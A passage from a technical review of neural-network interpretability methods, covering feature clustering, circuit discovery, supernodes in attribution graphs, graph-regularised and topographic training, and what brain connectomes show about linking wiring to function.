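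A correlation above 0.9 is fairly easy to reach here, because the prompts are short and most features are active on few tokens. If two features are each active only on the word "China", their correlation is 1. A "China" component may therefore be little more than the features active on that word in successive layers. Some of these features may represent the same information as it passes along the residual stream, rather than different steps of a calculation.

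The interventions are more informative than the correlations. Deng and colleagues asked the model about 10 countries, translations of 11 English words and transformations of 8 verbs, wording the questions differently from those that had produced the components. They removed the component for something in the question and amplified another. For example, they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component when asking for China's language, and counted the swap as successful if the model answered "English".

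| What they swapped | Countries | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing asked about (China for Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (capital for language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For countries, the single feature with the largest effect achieved 83%, 83% and 75% on the same three kinds of swap. Using the whole component therefore helps, but one feature accounts for most of the effect. Swaps of some verb relations failed almost completely. When Deng and colleagues swapped only the relation, the model never switched to a synonym, an antonym or a past tense, possibly because it represents these relations in attention heads. When they swapped the verb as well, it gave a correct synonym in 2% of cases.

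The components also differed in how specific they were. After Deng and colleagues removed components for countries or country facts, the model still correctly answered all the questions about other countries and facts and 93% of the translation questions. Removing verb components lowered accuracy on country questions to 73%, so those components contain features that unrelated tasks depend on.

The researchers chose the components partly by hand. Usually only two or three components in each prompt had a large effect. For countries, the researchers selected those whose removal changed the answer in the expected way. For words and verbs, they often had to combine several components. The success rates therefore show that some useful groups exist among the components, but not that a typical component has a clear function. The features' automatic descriptions were a poor guide, and none of the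 components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

### From skills to circuits

A different approach is to group the model's predictions, then look for the features that produce each group. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn many separate skills. They reasoned that if two predictions depend on the same skill, the same weights should matter for both. For each prediction, they therefore calculated the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, and compared the gradients' directions.

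They did this for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model (19 million non-embedding parameters) had predicted correctly with a probability above about 90%. The nodes of their graph are tokens in context, and the edges measure the angle between gradients. Spectral clustering with 400 clusters found many coherent groups. In most of them, the model was predicting the same token for a similar reason, but one group contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

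The method assumes that each prediction uses one skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic, since most tokens seem to depend on several. They also compared the cluster sizes with their theory of how models improve with scale. The theory predicted a slope of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But noisy artificial data gave similar curves, so this is weak support for the theory.

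*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) also clusters tokens in context, using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. It compares the clusters from Pythia-70M with SAE features and reports 259 matches in which one feature was active on at least 80% of a cluster's sampled tokens. Most of the matched features were active on under 5% of tokens from random clusters. Two different methods therefore find some of the same patterns, though a feature and a cluster could also match just because both correspond to a particular word.

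In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the search for circuits, first using gradient clustering to find thousands of behaviours. For each behaviour, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much every SAE feature in Pythia-70M contributed, and kept the features and edges with the largest effects. They also included nodes for the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. A feature can belong to any number of circuits, so the circuits don't divide the features into separate clusters.

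Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement by replacing everything outside a circuit with its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes were typically enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the right verb, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But many of these "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output, which are a weak baseline. The circuits that people can read also leave out much of the model's behavior. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", an 86-node circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's preference. Some features in that circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause.

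An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the classifier's circuit and removed the features that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, and to 93% after some retraining.

### Supernodes by hand and by algorithm

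Even a pruned circuit can be hard to read, so Ameisen and colleagues merged related features into supernodes by hand. Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Since late 2025, three groups have automated the merging, using quite different kinds of evidence.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, run each feature on four or five extra prompts and note where it is most active. One feature peaks on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and on the other prompts it peaks on various small words that come just before "capital", so it more likely promotes "capital" than detects "is". Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles and a name, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

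For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a human annotator had put 21 features into five. Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" for each of the other 49 states. They succeeded for 40 states with their supernodes for Texas and for 38 with the human ones. Random groups of the same size, drawn from the same layers, never worked. Their broader test covered four tasks:

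| Task | Swaps tried | Supernodes | Random groups | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures for all three methods are optimistic because Birardi and Paulo searched for an intervention strength that worked. For the supernodes and random groups, they also tried seven combinations of groups and counted the best. The comparison is still good because the "most influential" features had as much total influence on the output as the supernodes did. It shows that how features are grouped matters, not just how strong they are. The supernode method does much worse on founders and painters than on capitals, the task they developed it on.

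*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) applies spectral clustering to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron is described by two lists of numbers, one for how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and one for how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. Grouping neurons by the first list often gives different groups from grouping them by the second, so the method requires similarity on both. The weight of the edge between two neurons is the harmonic mean of the two cosine similarities, with negative values set to zero. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would give 0.5.

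They compared this with other methods on questions about state capitals, using 64 clusters. K-means produced very uneven clusters, and in 10.3% of the pairs it put together, the two neurons had opposite effects on every output. Their method reduced that share to almost zero. Using the plain Laplacian instead of the normalised one made the clusters very uneven again, as expected from a cut that doesn't account for group size. But the clusters from their method are not well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and about 0 means neurons on the border between two. The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters themselves.

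Most clusters have little effect when switched off alone, but some have clear effects. The model originally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. With one cluster switched off, it answers "Texas" instead, as if it had identified the state but not its capital. Switching off a cluster for Dallas and Texas lowers the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raises that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

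Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, do not use edges. They give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to sort them into supernodes, which costs 5 to 60 cents per graph. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They also tested whether a language model could pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belonged to a given supernode. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic supernodes made from the 50 most influential features, 67% for human ones and 22% for random ones.

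This test favours the automatic method because that method groups features by their descriptions. A person may group two features because they do the same job on this prompt, even if their descriptions differ. When the language model had to recognise texts that activate a supernode's features, it scored about 82% with both the automatic and the human groups. Patel and colleagues also note that their method ignores how features influence each other, and that its groups were too coarse to show the known structure of arithmetic.

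In 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, their method found a supernode for the intermediate step (the state or country). Suppressing it made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. All three methods therefore find a group for the state in this kind of question, and interventions confirm in each case that the group matters. This group is unlikely to be an artefact of one method, because it appears in two different models, with two types of transcoder feature and with neurons. However, researchers knew about this step before they designed the algorithms. To see what happens without a known answer, Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model select the ten most promising, and judged two of those to be interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to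 follow the North" with "Fork", the start of a river's name.

### Pairing concepts with mechanisms

Co-occurrence graphs cover a whole body of text but don't measure influence, which attribution graphs trace on only one prompt. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) build both kinds of graph on the same features in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They ran a Gemma 2 model on a biology textbook and kept features more characteristic of it than of history and geology textbooks. One graph joins features that appear in the same sentences, and the other joins layer 20 features to layer 21 features through a transcoder's features.

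For a chosen sentence, the edge from feature a to feature b has the weight

F(a→b) = Σₜ Σₖ aₜ · rₐₖ · zₜₖ · wₖᵦ · bₜ.

Here aₜ and bₜ are 1 if features a and b are active on token t and 0 otherwise, and zₜₖ is the activation of transcoder feature k. The term rₐₖ measures how strongly a's direction drives k, and wₖᵦ measures how strongly k's output drives b. If rₐₖ is 0.5, wₖᵦ is 0.3 and zₜₖ is 2, a token on which a and b are both active adds 0.3 to the edge.

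This is closer to a mechanism than co-occurrence alone, but it shares some of its limitations. Winnicki and colleagues set negative values of r and w to zero, so the graph can't show one feature suppressing another. An edge may also get a large weight when b is active mainly for another reason, for instance because its information was already in the residual stream. They caution that an edge is not a claim of unique causal structure.

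They tested the co-occurrence graph against the textbook's organisation. With co-occurrence defined as appearing in the same sentence, 87% of the edge weight joined features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. With co-occurrence defined as appearing in the same chapter, this fell to 23%. The 87% is partly a result of the filter, which tends to keep features concentrated in particular parts of the book. Repeating the whole procedure, including the filter, after shuffling the sentences between chapters would show how much of the agreement comes from the filter.

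## Training networks to be smooth over a graph or a surface

Most of the methods described so far look for groups in a trained network. Researchers can also train a network to form groups, as Filan and colleagues did with their eigenvalue penalty. A gentler method is to choose which units count as neighbours and penalise differences between them. Because the training rewards these groups, they aren't evidence of how ordinary networks are organised. They may still make the new network easier to understand, and the experiments have to be judged on whether they do.

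### A penalty on rough activations

Tong, van Dijk and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization*, used the standard measure of smoothness as a penalty. They drew a graph over the neurons in one layer and trained the network to minimise

task loss + α·z'Lz,

where z is the list of the layer's activations on an input and α sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the penalty pulls each neuron's activation towards those of its neighbours.

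The paper gives z'Lz as the sum of Wᵢⱼ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, without the square, as does the version that Tong and colleagues published in 2020. This is presumably a misprint, since the two expressions aren't equal, but anyone who implements the printed sum will get a different penalty. Suppose five neurons in a row have activations that go from 0 to 1. A sudden jump between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty with or without the square. A steady rise in steps of 0.25 adds 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 with the square and 1 without it. The squared penalty therefore favours gradual change over flat patches with sharp borders, while the printed one is the same for both.

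Their main example is an MNIST digit classifier. They arranged 64 neurons of one layer in an 8-by-8 grid, applied the penalty, and fed the grid into three convolutional layers as if it were a small image. Each digit activated its own region of the grid, except 4, which had no region and served as the default. When the network mistook a 9 for a 7, the region for 7 was active too.

The penalty may not be the only reason the maps are easy to read. The convolutional layers also treat nearby neurons as related, and the regions became compact when Tong and colleagues added those layers. In the comparison network, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons in a fully connected layer, along with all their weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. A map of the neurons therefore looks like noise even if many of them respond to the same digit. Sorting the comparison network's neurons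 by similarity after training would show how much of the improvement comes from order alone.

Tong and colleagues compared accuracy on MNIST with two common penalties, using ten runs for each:

| Penalty | Strength | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10⁻⁴ | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| L2 | 10⁻⁴ | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Graph penalty | 10⁻³ | 99.3% | 98.0% |

Training accuracy without a penalty was 99.1%, and the standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so the graph penalty did no measurable harm. A training step with the graph penalty took 266 milliseconds, about the same as with L2 and 14% longer than with no penalty. However, each penalty's strength was chosen by cross-validation, which favours settings that keep accuracy high. The table doesn't show how a penalty strong enough to produce a very tidy map would affect accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that stronger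 penalties reduce what the network can represent.

The graph doesn't have to be a grid. Capsule networks represent each digit by a list of 16 numbers, and normally the third number for a 2 is unrelated to the third number for a 5. Tong and colleagues used a graph that connected the ten digits' first numbers to each other, then their second numbers, and so on. After training, a single position in the list controlled line thickness for every digit. This shared ordering is a useful convention that the graph imposed, not a discovery.

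In another test, the data had three large clusters, each made of two smaller ones, and the layer had six neurons joined in three pairs. Each pair learned to detect one large cluster, with one neuron for each smaller cluster inside it. An ordinary autoencoder did not show this hierarchy clearly, but the researchers had given the regularised network a graph that already matched it.

### Learning the graph from activations

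When the right graph is unknown, Tong and colleagues learn it from the network. They first train an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) without the penalty, and build a graph from the similarities between its neurons' activations. They then train for a while with the penalty on that graph and rebuild the graph from the new activations. They repeat these two steps until the graph settles.

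The edge between neurons i and j has the weight

K = ½ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/σᵢ²) + ½ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/σⱼ²),

where zᵢ is now the list of neuron i's activations over many inputs. The scale σᵢ is the distance from neuron i to its k-th nearest neighbour, so the weights depend on relative distances and not on how large the activations are.

To test the loop, they made datasets with a known number of independent features. The dataset for n features contained all 2ⁿ combinations of n zeros and ones, plus a little noise. In over 50 trials, the average number of connected components in the learned graph matched the true number of features for each dataset.

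This is a good check that the loop can recover independent factors. The layer needs about n separate signals to rebuild n features that vary independently, and the penalty merges neurons whenever merging does little harm, so about n groups should remain. The result therefore reflects the data at least as much as the network. It doesn't show that an autoencoder trained without the penalty would have divided its neurons into the same groups.

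The loop can also return a single connected graph. It did so on protein measurements from developing T cells, which change gradually and then branch into two types, and activity moved across the graph as the cells matured. On gene activity from over 4,000 cells of the developing mouse brain, 20 artificial neurons formed six components. Tong and colleagues used known marker genes to match each component to a cell type or a few related types, which is outside evidence that the groups are biologically meaningful. The largest component followed the development of biological neurons from an intermediate stage to maturity.

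### What the loop amplifies

Still, the loop has a built-in bias because it makes similar neurons more similar, then strengthens the links between them based on that increase. Smoothing turns noise into groups even when the graph is fixed, and here the groups also change the graph.

A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose four neurons form two pairs, and the squared distance between neurons in different pairs is 1.5 times the squared distance within a pair. Leave out the task loss, set each σ to the distance to the nearest neighbour, and in each round apply the low-pass filter (I + L)⁻¹ before rebuilding the graph:

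| Round | Squared distance between pairs, relative to within pairs | Edge weight between pairs, relative to within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2% |
| 4 | 13.2 | under 0.001% |

After four rounds, the graph has two separate components. A starting ratio of 1.05 instead of 1.5 gives the same result after eleven rounds. Squared distances between four unrelated neurons, measured on 1,000 inputs, would typically vary by about 5% by chance, so the loop can turn sampling noise into separate components. With a fixed σ, the loop would instead make all four neurons alike, because shrinking distances would push every edge weight towards 1.

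In real training, the task loss works against this. Tong and colleagues describe the reconstruction error as a repulsive force that stops the graph from collapsing. The penalty alone is zero whenever all the neurons in a component are equal, but a layer of identical neurons can't reconstruct much. The number of groups therefore depends on the balance between the two losses. Doubling α might merge two groups that would otherwise be reported as distinct. Running the loop from several random starts, at several values of α, and on data with no planted features would show which groups are robust.

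The penalty z'Lz also falls when the activations shrink. On the two joined triangles, multiplying the rough signal (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) by 0.1 reduces its score from 5 to 0.05, far below the smooth signal (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which scores 1. A ReLU network can shrink a layer's activations and compensate with larger outgoing weights, leaving every output unchanged, so a falling penalty during training does not prove that the activations have become smoother. Batch normalisation prevents this shrinking by fixing the scale of each neuron's activations. Tong and colleagues mention it as an option for limiting the scale.

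### Smoothing the directions in a sparse autoencoder

The same penalty can act on an SAE's parameters instead of a layer's activations. Each SAE feature has a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activations. This vector has one entry per neuron, so it is a signal on a graph of neurons. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (ICML 2026), Yeon, Cinus and colleagues build a graph from the neurons' co-activation and train the SAE so that each decoder vector is smooth on it. They argue that behaviours such as refusing a harmful request depend on structure spread across many neurons, which ordinary SAE training ignores by treating features as independent.

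The natural penalty on a decoder vector d is d'Ld. On the two triangles, a feature of length 1 that uses a single neuron with two edges scores 2. A feature spread evenly over one triangle scores 0.33, and one spread evenly over neurons 1, 3 and 5 scores 1.67. The penalty favours features that cover a group of co-active neurons over those that use one neuron or cut across groups. A researcher who later clusters the features by direction should therefore expect to find the co-activation graph again.

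Yeon and colleagues use the resulting directions to steer models. A controller with two gates determines when to intervene. On Llama-3-8B, adding the graph term to this system raised their selective refusal score by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench. The score is high when a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. They also report that the method works on Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models and preserves performance on ordinary tasks.

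These are large gains from one added term, but the term has two parts, and removing it removes both. The squared entries in d'Ld amount to an ordinary L2 penalty in which well-connected neurons count for more. Only the products of different neurons' entries depend on which neurons are linked. A general penalty on the weights can help steering without any graph. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that adding a small L2 penalty to the SAE's weights roughly doubled the success rate of steering in experiments on Pythia-70M.

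The best control is a shuffled graph, which keeps the edge weights but assigns the nodes to neurons at random. If an SAE trained on the shuffled graph steered just as well, the benefit would come from regularisation in general and not from co-activation. The gains of 20.1 and 16.8 points come from comparing training with and without the graph term, so they don't distinguish between these two explanations.

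A series of posts from 2025 on structured priors for SAEs helps explain what such a penalty assumes. In one of them, Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, derive the graph penalty from a probability distribution over feature values. If the values z are Gaussian with probability proportional to

exp(−½ z'(L + εI)z),

then the cost of an unlikely z is ½z'Lz plus a small penalty on its size. The covariance of this distribution is (L + εI)⁻¹. On the two triangles with ε = 1, it gives nodes 1 and 2 a correlation of 7/15, or 0.47, and nodes 1 and 6 one of 0.07. Adding the penalty therefore amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that linked features rise and fall together.

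They tested this on a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that connects the activity of different layers, using GPT-2 and short children's stories. They built the graph from the similarity of sentences, linking each to its 256 nearest neighbours, though they don't explain how links between sentences become links between features. They then measured how well the trained features recovered the neighbourhoods in that graph:

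| | Ordinary L1 penalty | Graph penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| Features that never activate | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Correct among the top 64 neighbours | 1.29% | 1.34% |
| Correct among the top 256 neighbours | 5.47% | 5.28% |
| Ranking score for the top 64 (NDCG) | 0.213 | 0.209 |

The results don't support Li, Panteleev and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty aligns the features with the graph, because the differences are tiny and two of the three neighbourhood measures in the table favour the ordinary version. This should have been an easy test, since the same graph was used for training and scoring. The experiment also has no shuffled graph for comparison. The average activation value fell from 1.39 to 0.73, which is consistent with the crosscoder reducing the penalty partly by shrinking its activations, although features were also active about twice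 as often.

### Networks on a sheet

Topographic networks use a graph based on the units' positions in space. Each unit has a position on a flat sheet, and training rewards nearby units for being similar. This design is inspired by the brain's cortex, where neighbouring cells often respond to similar things. One family is the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), which Lee and colleagues introduced for vision in 2020 and Margalit and colleagues extended to all of a network's layers in 2024. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* uses an 18-layer version trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, in which each unit was assigned its position before training.

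Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, extended the idea to a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They put the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28-by-28 grid. Within small neighbourhoods, they compute the correlation between every pair of units over a batch of text and compare it with the inverse of their distance. The spatial loss is

½(1 − corr(r, d)),

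where r lists the pairs' correlations and d lists their inverse distances. Suppose three units sit in a row, so that the inverse distances are 1 for the two neighbouring pairs and 0.5 for the two ends. If the activations of neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and those of the ends 0.2, the loss is 0. If one neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.2 and the other two pairs have 0.6, it is 0.75.

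This loss avoids some of the problems with z'Lz. Correlations don't change when activations shrink, so the model can't lower the loss by scaling activations down. Adding 0.3 to all three correlations also leaves the loss unchanged, so making all the units more alike doesn't help. But the model still lowered the loss through a shortcut, by passing the same spatial pattern from each layer to the next. Rathi and colleagues blocked this by giving the units a different random arrangement in every layer.

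The model's prediction loss rose from 2.966 to 3.075, although they describe the drop in performance as virtually nothing. That rise means about 12% higher perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens the model is choosing between). The model's score on BLiMP, a grammar test, fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which they trained the model further, rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

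*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) applies the reward to weights instead of activations. It arranges a layer's output units on a sheet, so that the weights from each input form a map over the sheet. It blurs each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, then rewards a high cosine similarity between the map and its blurred copy. Making all the weights smaller doesn't increase this reward either, but giving every unit the same incoming weights does, so the task loss again has to keep the units different.

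The drop in performance depends on the strength of the reward. In a matched comparison on ImageNet, their 18-layer network lost 3% of its performance and a TDANN lost 6%. At the strongest setting, their network lost 25%, compared with 41% for LLCNN-G, an earlier topographic design. Small language models trained this way scored close to their ordinary counterparts on BLiMP.

Other designs change the connections themselves. *Topoformer* (2025) restricts parts of the attention mechanism to local connections and has no smoothness loss. Brain-inspired modular training, introduced in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), gives each neuron a position and penalizes every connection in proportion to its length. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarizes the method as "L1 + Local + Swap". L1 removes weak connections, the local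 term is the length penalty, and the procedure occasionally swaps the positions of two neurons if this reduces the total connection length.

The swaps change a network's layout without changing what it computes. For example, a connection of weight 2 that spans a distance of 9 adds 18 to the weighted wiring length. Swapping one of its neurons into the position next to the other reduces this to 2. A swap therefore only makes existing structure easier to see, while the penalties on weights change which connections the network learns.

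### How much the maps show

The usual evidence for these models is a map of which units prefer one kind of input to another. Rathi and colleagues compared responses to nouns and verbs and measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring units have unrelated values and approaches 1 when they are very similar. Before computing the maps, they blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, which records the average of many neurons:

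| | Without blurring | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The brain scans used for comparison scored 0.96. Blurring alone raised the ordinary model from almost no clustering to more than TopoLM had without blurring, so the models should be compared on their unblurred scores. Even those scores are partly guaranteed, because if neighbouring units rise and fall together on most text, the difference between their average responses to nouns and to verbs will usually be similar too.

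A model can score high even if none of its units has a clear preference. On another set of words, without blurring, Topoformer scored 0.60 for concrete nouns and verbs and 0.61 for abstract ones, although no unit had a statistically significant preference in either case.

On the same words, TopoLM's clustering was 0.80 for concrete nouns and verbs but only 0.23 for abstract ones, which matches an earlier finding from brain scans. The ordinary model scored 0.11 and 0.12. The spatial loss contains no information about nouns, verbs or concreteness, so this difference came from what the model learned about the words, and the layout made it visible. Similarly, the training used by Deb and colleagues put similar units together, but the images determined which categories were similar. Their networks' maps for faces and bodies resembled each other (a similarity of 0.79), while the maps for faces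 and scenes did not (−0.41).

### Removing or replacing a patch

For interpretability, the important test is to disable a patch and measure the effect on the model's predictions. If disabling a patch of noun-selective units harmed noun prediction much more than verb prediction, the map would help explain the model's computation. The map alone can't show whether this would happen, because a unit may respond to nouns without helping to predict them.

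The experiments so far mostly test something else. In one they call "lesioning", Deb and colleagues deleted the smallest weights throughout the network rather than the units in one place. Topographic networks lost less performance than ordinary ones as the share of deleted weights grew. The language models also kept working when the researchers shrank the sheets, which reduced one model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters. This suggests that neighbouring units had become partly interchangeable. Removing a few units from a patch might therefore have little effect, and only removing the whole patch would reveal its role.

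Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, came closer to the test. They trained small vision transformers on 100 classes of photographs and added the penalty

α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers neighbouring units on a grid and wᵢ is the list of unit i's weights. This is the Laplacian penalty applied to weights. They refer to it as TopoLoss, the name Deb and colleagues gave to their own loss, but it lacks the comparison with a blurred copy, and a network can lower it by shrinking its weights.

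For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied those units' activations from an image of the class into the network's run on an image of another class and measured how much the output changed. They then divided this by the change from copying 16 random units:

| Penalty strength | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
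|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

The most active units became more influential as the penalty increased, but the selectivity of individual units for classes barely changed (from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty organises units into causally important spatial clusters without making single units easier to interpret.

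The first half of that conclusion goes too far, because they chose the 16 units by activation, not by position. These units are 9.95 apart on average, compared with 10.62 for random units on this grid and 2.14 for a compact 4-by-4 patch, so they are still scattered over almost the whole sheet. At the weaker setting, their influence rose by a third while the average distance between them hardly changed. The penalty seems to have concentrated influence in fewer units, but those units don't form a patch.

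The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value below 0.0001 suggests, because the test treats 60 combinations of class and training run as independent observations, although there were only three trained networks per setting. Comparing those networks directly gives p = 0.08. In a smaller network the ratio never exceeded 1.42. The paper also reports that an SAE needed 11% fewer active features after training with the strong penalty. This result is hard to interpret because lower accuracy could explain much of it, and because the paper describes an SAE limited to 32 active features per token but reports more than 1,100.

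A better control than shuffling the grid would be a penalty that links every unit to every other, which pulls all the weights towards their average without creating neighbourhoods. If influence became just as concentrated under that penalty, the grid's spatial structure would not explain the concentration. Shuffling the grid would not help because the units have no order before training, so a shuffled grid is equivalent to the original.

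Architecture also affects how much can be learned from disabling a patch. In TopoLM, the sheet holds what each attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so information from earlier layers can bypass a disabled patch. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) removes this bypass. After each transformer layer, a trained matrix maps all the activity onto a sheet, and the next layer receives only what is on the sheet. Silencing a patch therefore blocks everything that would have passed through those units at that point, which makes a selective effect much easier to interpret. The model also joins its vision, audio and language sheets into one continuous surface.

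### Imposed structure as a property of the network

An imposed layout is an artefact if someone presents it as a discovery about neural networks. Tong and colleagues' digit regions exist because the training penalty favoured them, and another random start would probably put the region for 7 in a different corner. Researchers also cannot use a map from TopoLM to find the noun units in Llama, because Llama's units are not arranged on a sheet.

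The same layout can nevertheless reflect a property of the network itself. Deb and colleagues distinguish between making a map by rearranging the units of a finished network, which leaves its computation unchanged, and by training with a spatial reward, which changes the weights. In both vision and language models, they found that greater smoothness went with activity that varied along fewer independent directions, whereas accuracy did not predict the number of directions. Rearranging units can't change that number, so the training must have altered the representation. Rearrangement also can't account for the networks' resistance to pruning.

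Structure that a person imposes can still be useful. Programmers choose how to divide a program into files, and the division helps because they can change one file and predict what else will be affected. A topographic network would need to allow the same kind of prediction, and the experiments haven't yet shown that it does. Golechha and colleagues' clustered image classifier is a reason for caution, because its blocks specialised in classes but so did blocks of an ordinary network.

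Such training can help only with models whose developers agree to use it, and the published language models trained this way are tiny by current standards. A 12% rise in perplexity would be a lot to ask of a company training a frontier model. It might be acceptable if disabling one patch reliably removed one ability and left the others alone, but not if the only benefit were a map that is easier to look at.

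## What brain wiring and brain maps show

Topographic networks imitate the cortex, where a neuron's position comes from anatomy and growth, not from a training penalty. Many graphs of artificial networks are based on the idea that the connections between units are a guide to what the units do. Nervous systems are a good place to test this idea because researchers now have both a connectome and recordings of the neurons' activity for a few animals.

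### The worm and the fly

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the simplest test case. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, which researchers can identify individually in every animal, and the connections are much the same from worm to worm. Researchers have had most of the connectome since the 1980s. A 2011 analysis, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, describes the wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not sufficient.

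Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the way signals spread between its neurons. They activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded the other neurons in the head with calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow. They measured the sign, strength and timing of the effect for 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all such pairs among the head's 188 neurons. Signals did not spread as models based on anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from extrasynaptic signalling, which a map of synapses omits because molecules released by one neuron reach others without a synapse between them.

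*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports communities of neurons from a computational model built on the connectome. These also differ meaningfully from the six communities that other researchers had found in the network of measured signals, although the two sets cover different neurons, so an exact comparison isn't possible. The simulation has no extrasynaptic signals, whereas the measurements include effects that travel by any route.

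A worm connectome also doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes stimulation experiments as one way to find out, and compares the responses in its simulation with those that Randi and colleagues measured. Clustering the worm's synapses without their signs is like clustering a neural network using the absolute values of its weights.

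The first whole-brain connectome of an adult fruit fly, from 2024, is over 400 times larger. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, it has 130,000 neurons and millions of connections. About 30% of the neurons belong to a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that are also densely connected to each other. Some may collect signals from many places, and others may broadcast signals widely. These roles are hypotheses based on wiring, and the data are meant as a foundation for experiments on neural activity.

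The rich club is hard to cluster. If a neuron integrates input from many regions, an algorithm that puts each neuron in one group has to assign it to one region and ignore the rest. Shilov and colleagues avoided a similar problem in Llama by removing 17 always-on neurons, but the rich club makes up 30% of the fly's brain, which is too much to leave out of a description of the brain's organisation.

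### Connected neurons in mouse visual cortex

The largest dataset that combines wiring with activity comes from a single mouse. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), the MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched natural and artificial videos. The researchers then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

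Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test whether connected neurons respond to similar things. Correcting the automatic reconstruction by hand takes a lot of work, so they focused on 148 neurons and the 4,811 neurons with known responses that receive synapses from them. They measured similarity by signal correlation, the correlation between two neurons' responses to the same videos. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses so that they could calculate this correlation over 250 ten-second clips, many more than the mouse had watched repeatedly. In separate mice, correlations calculated from such a model's predictions closely matched those measured directly.

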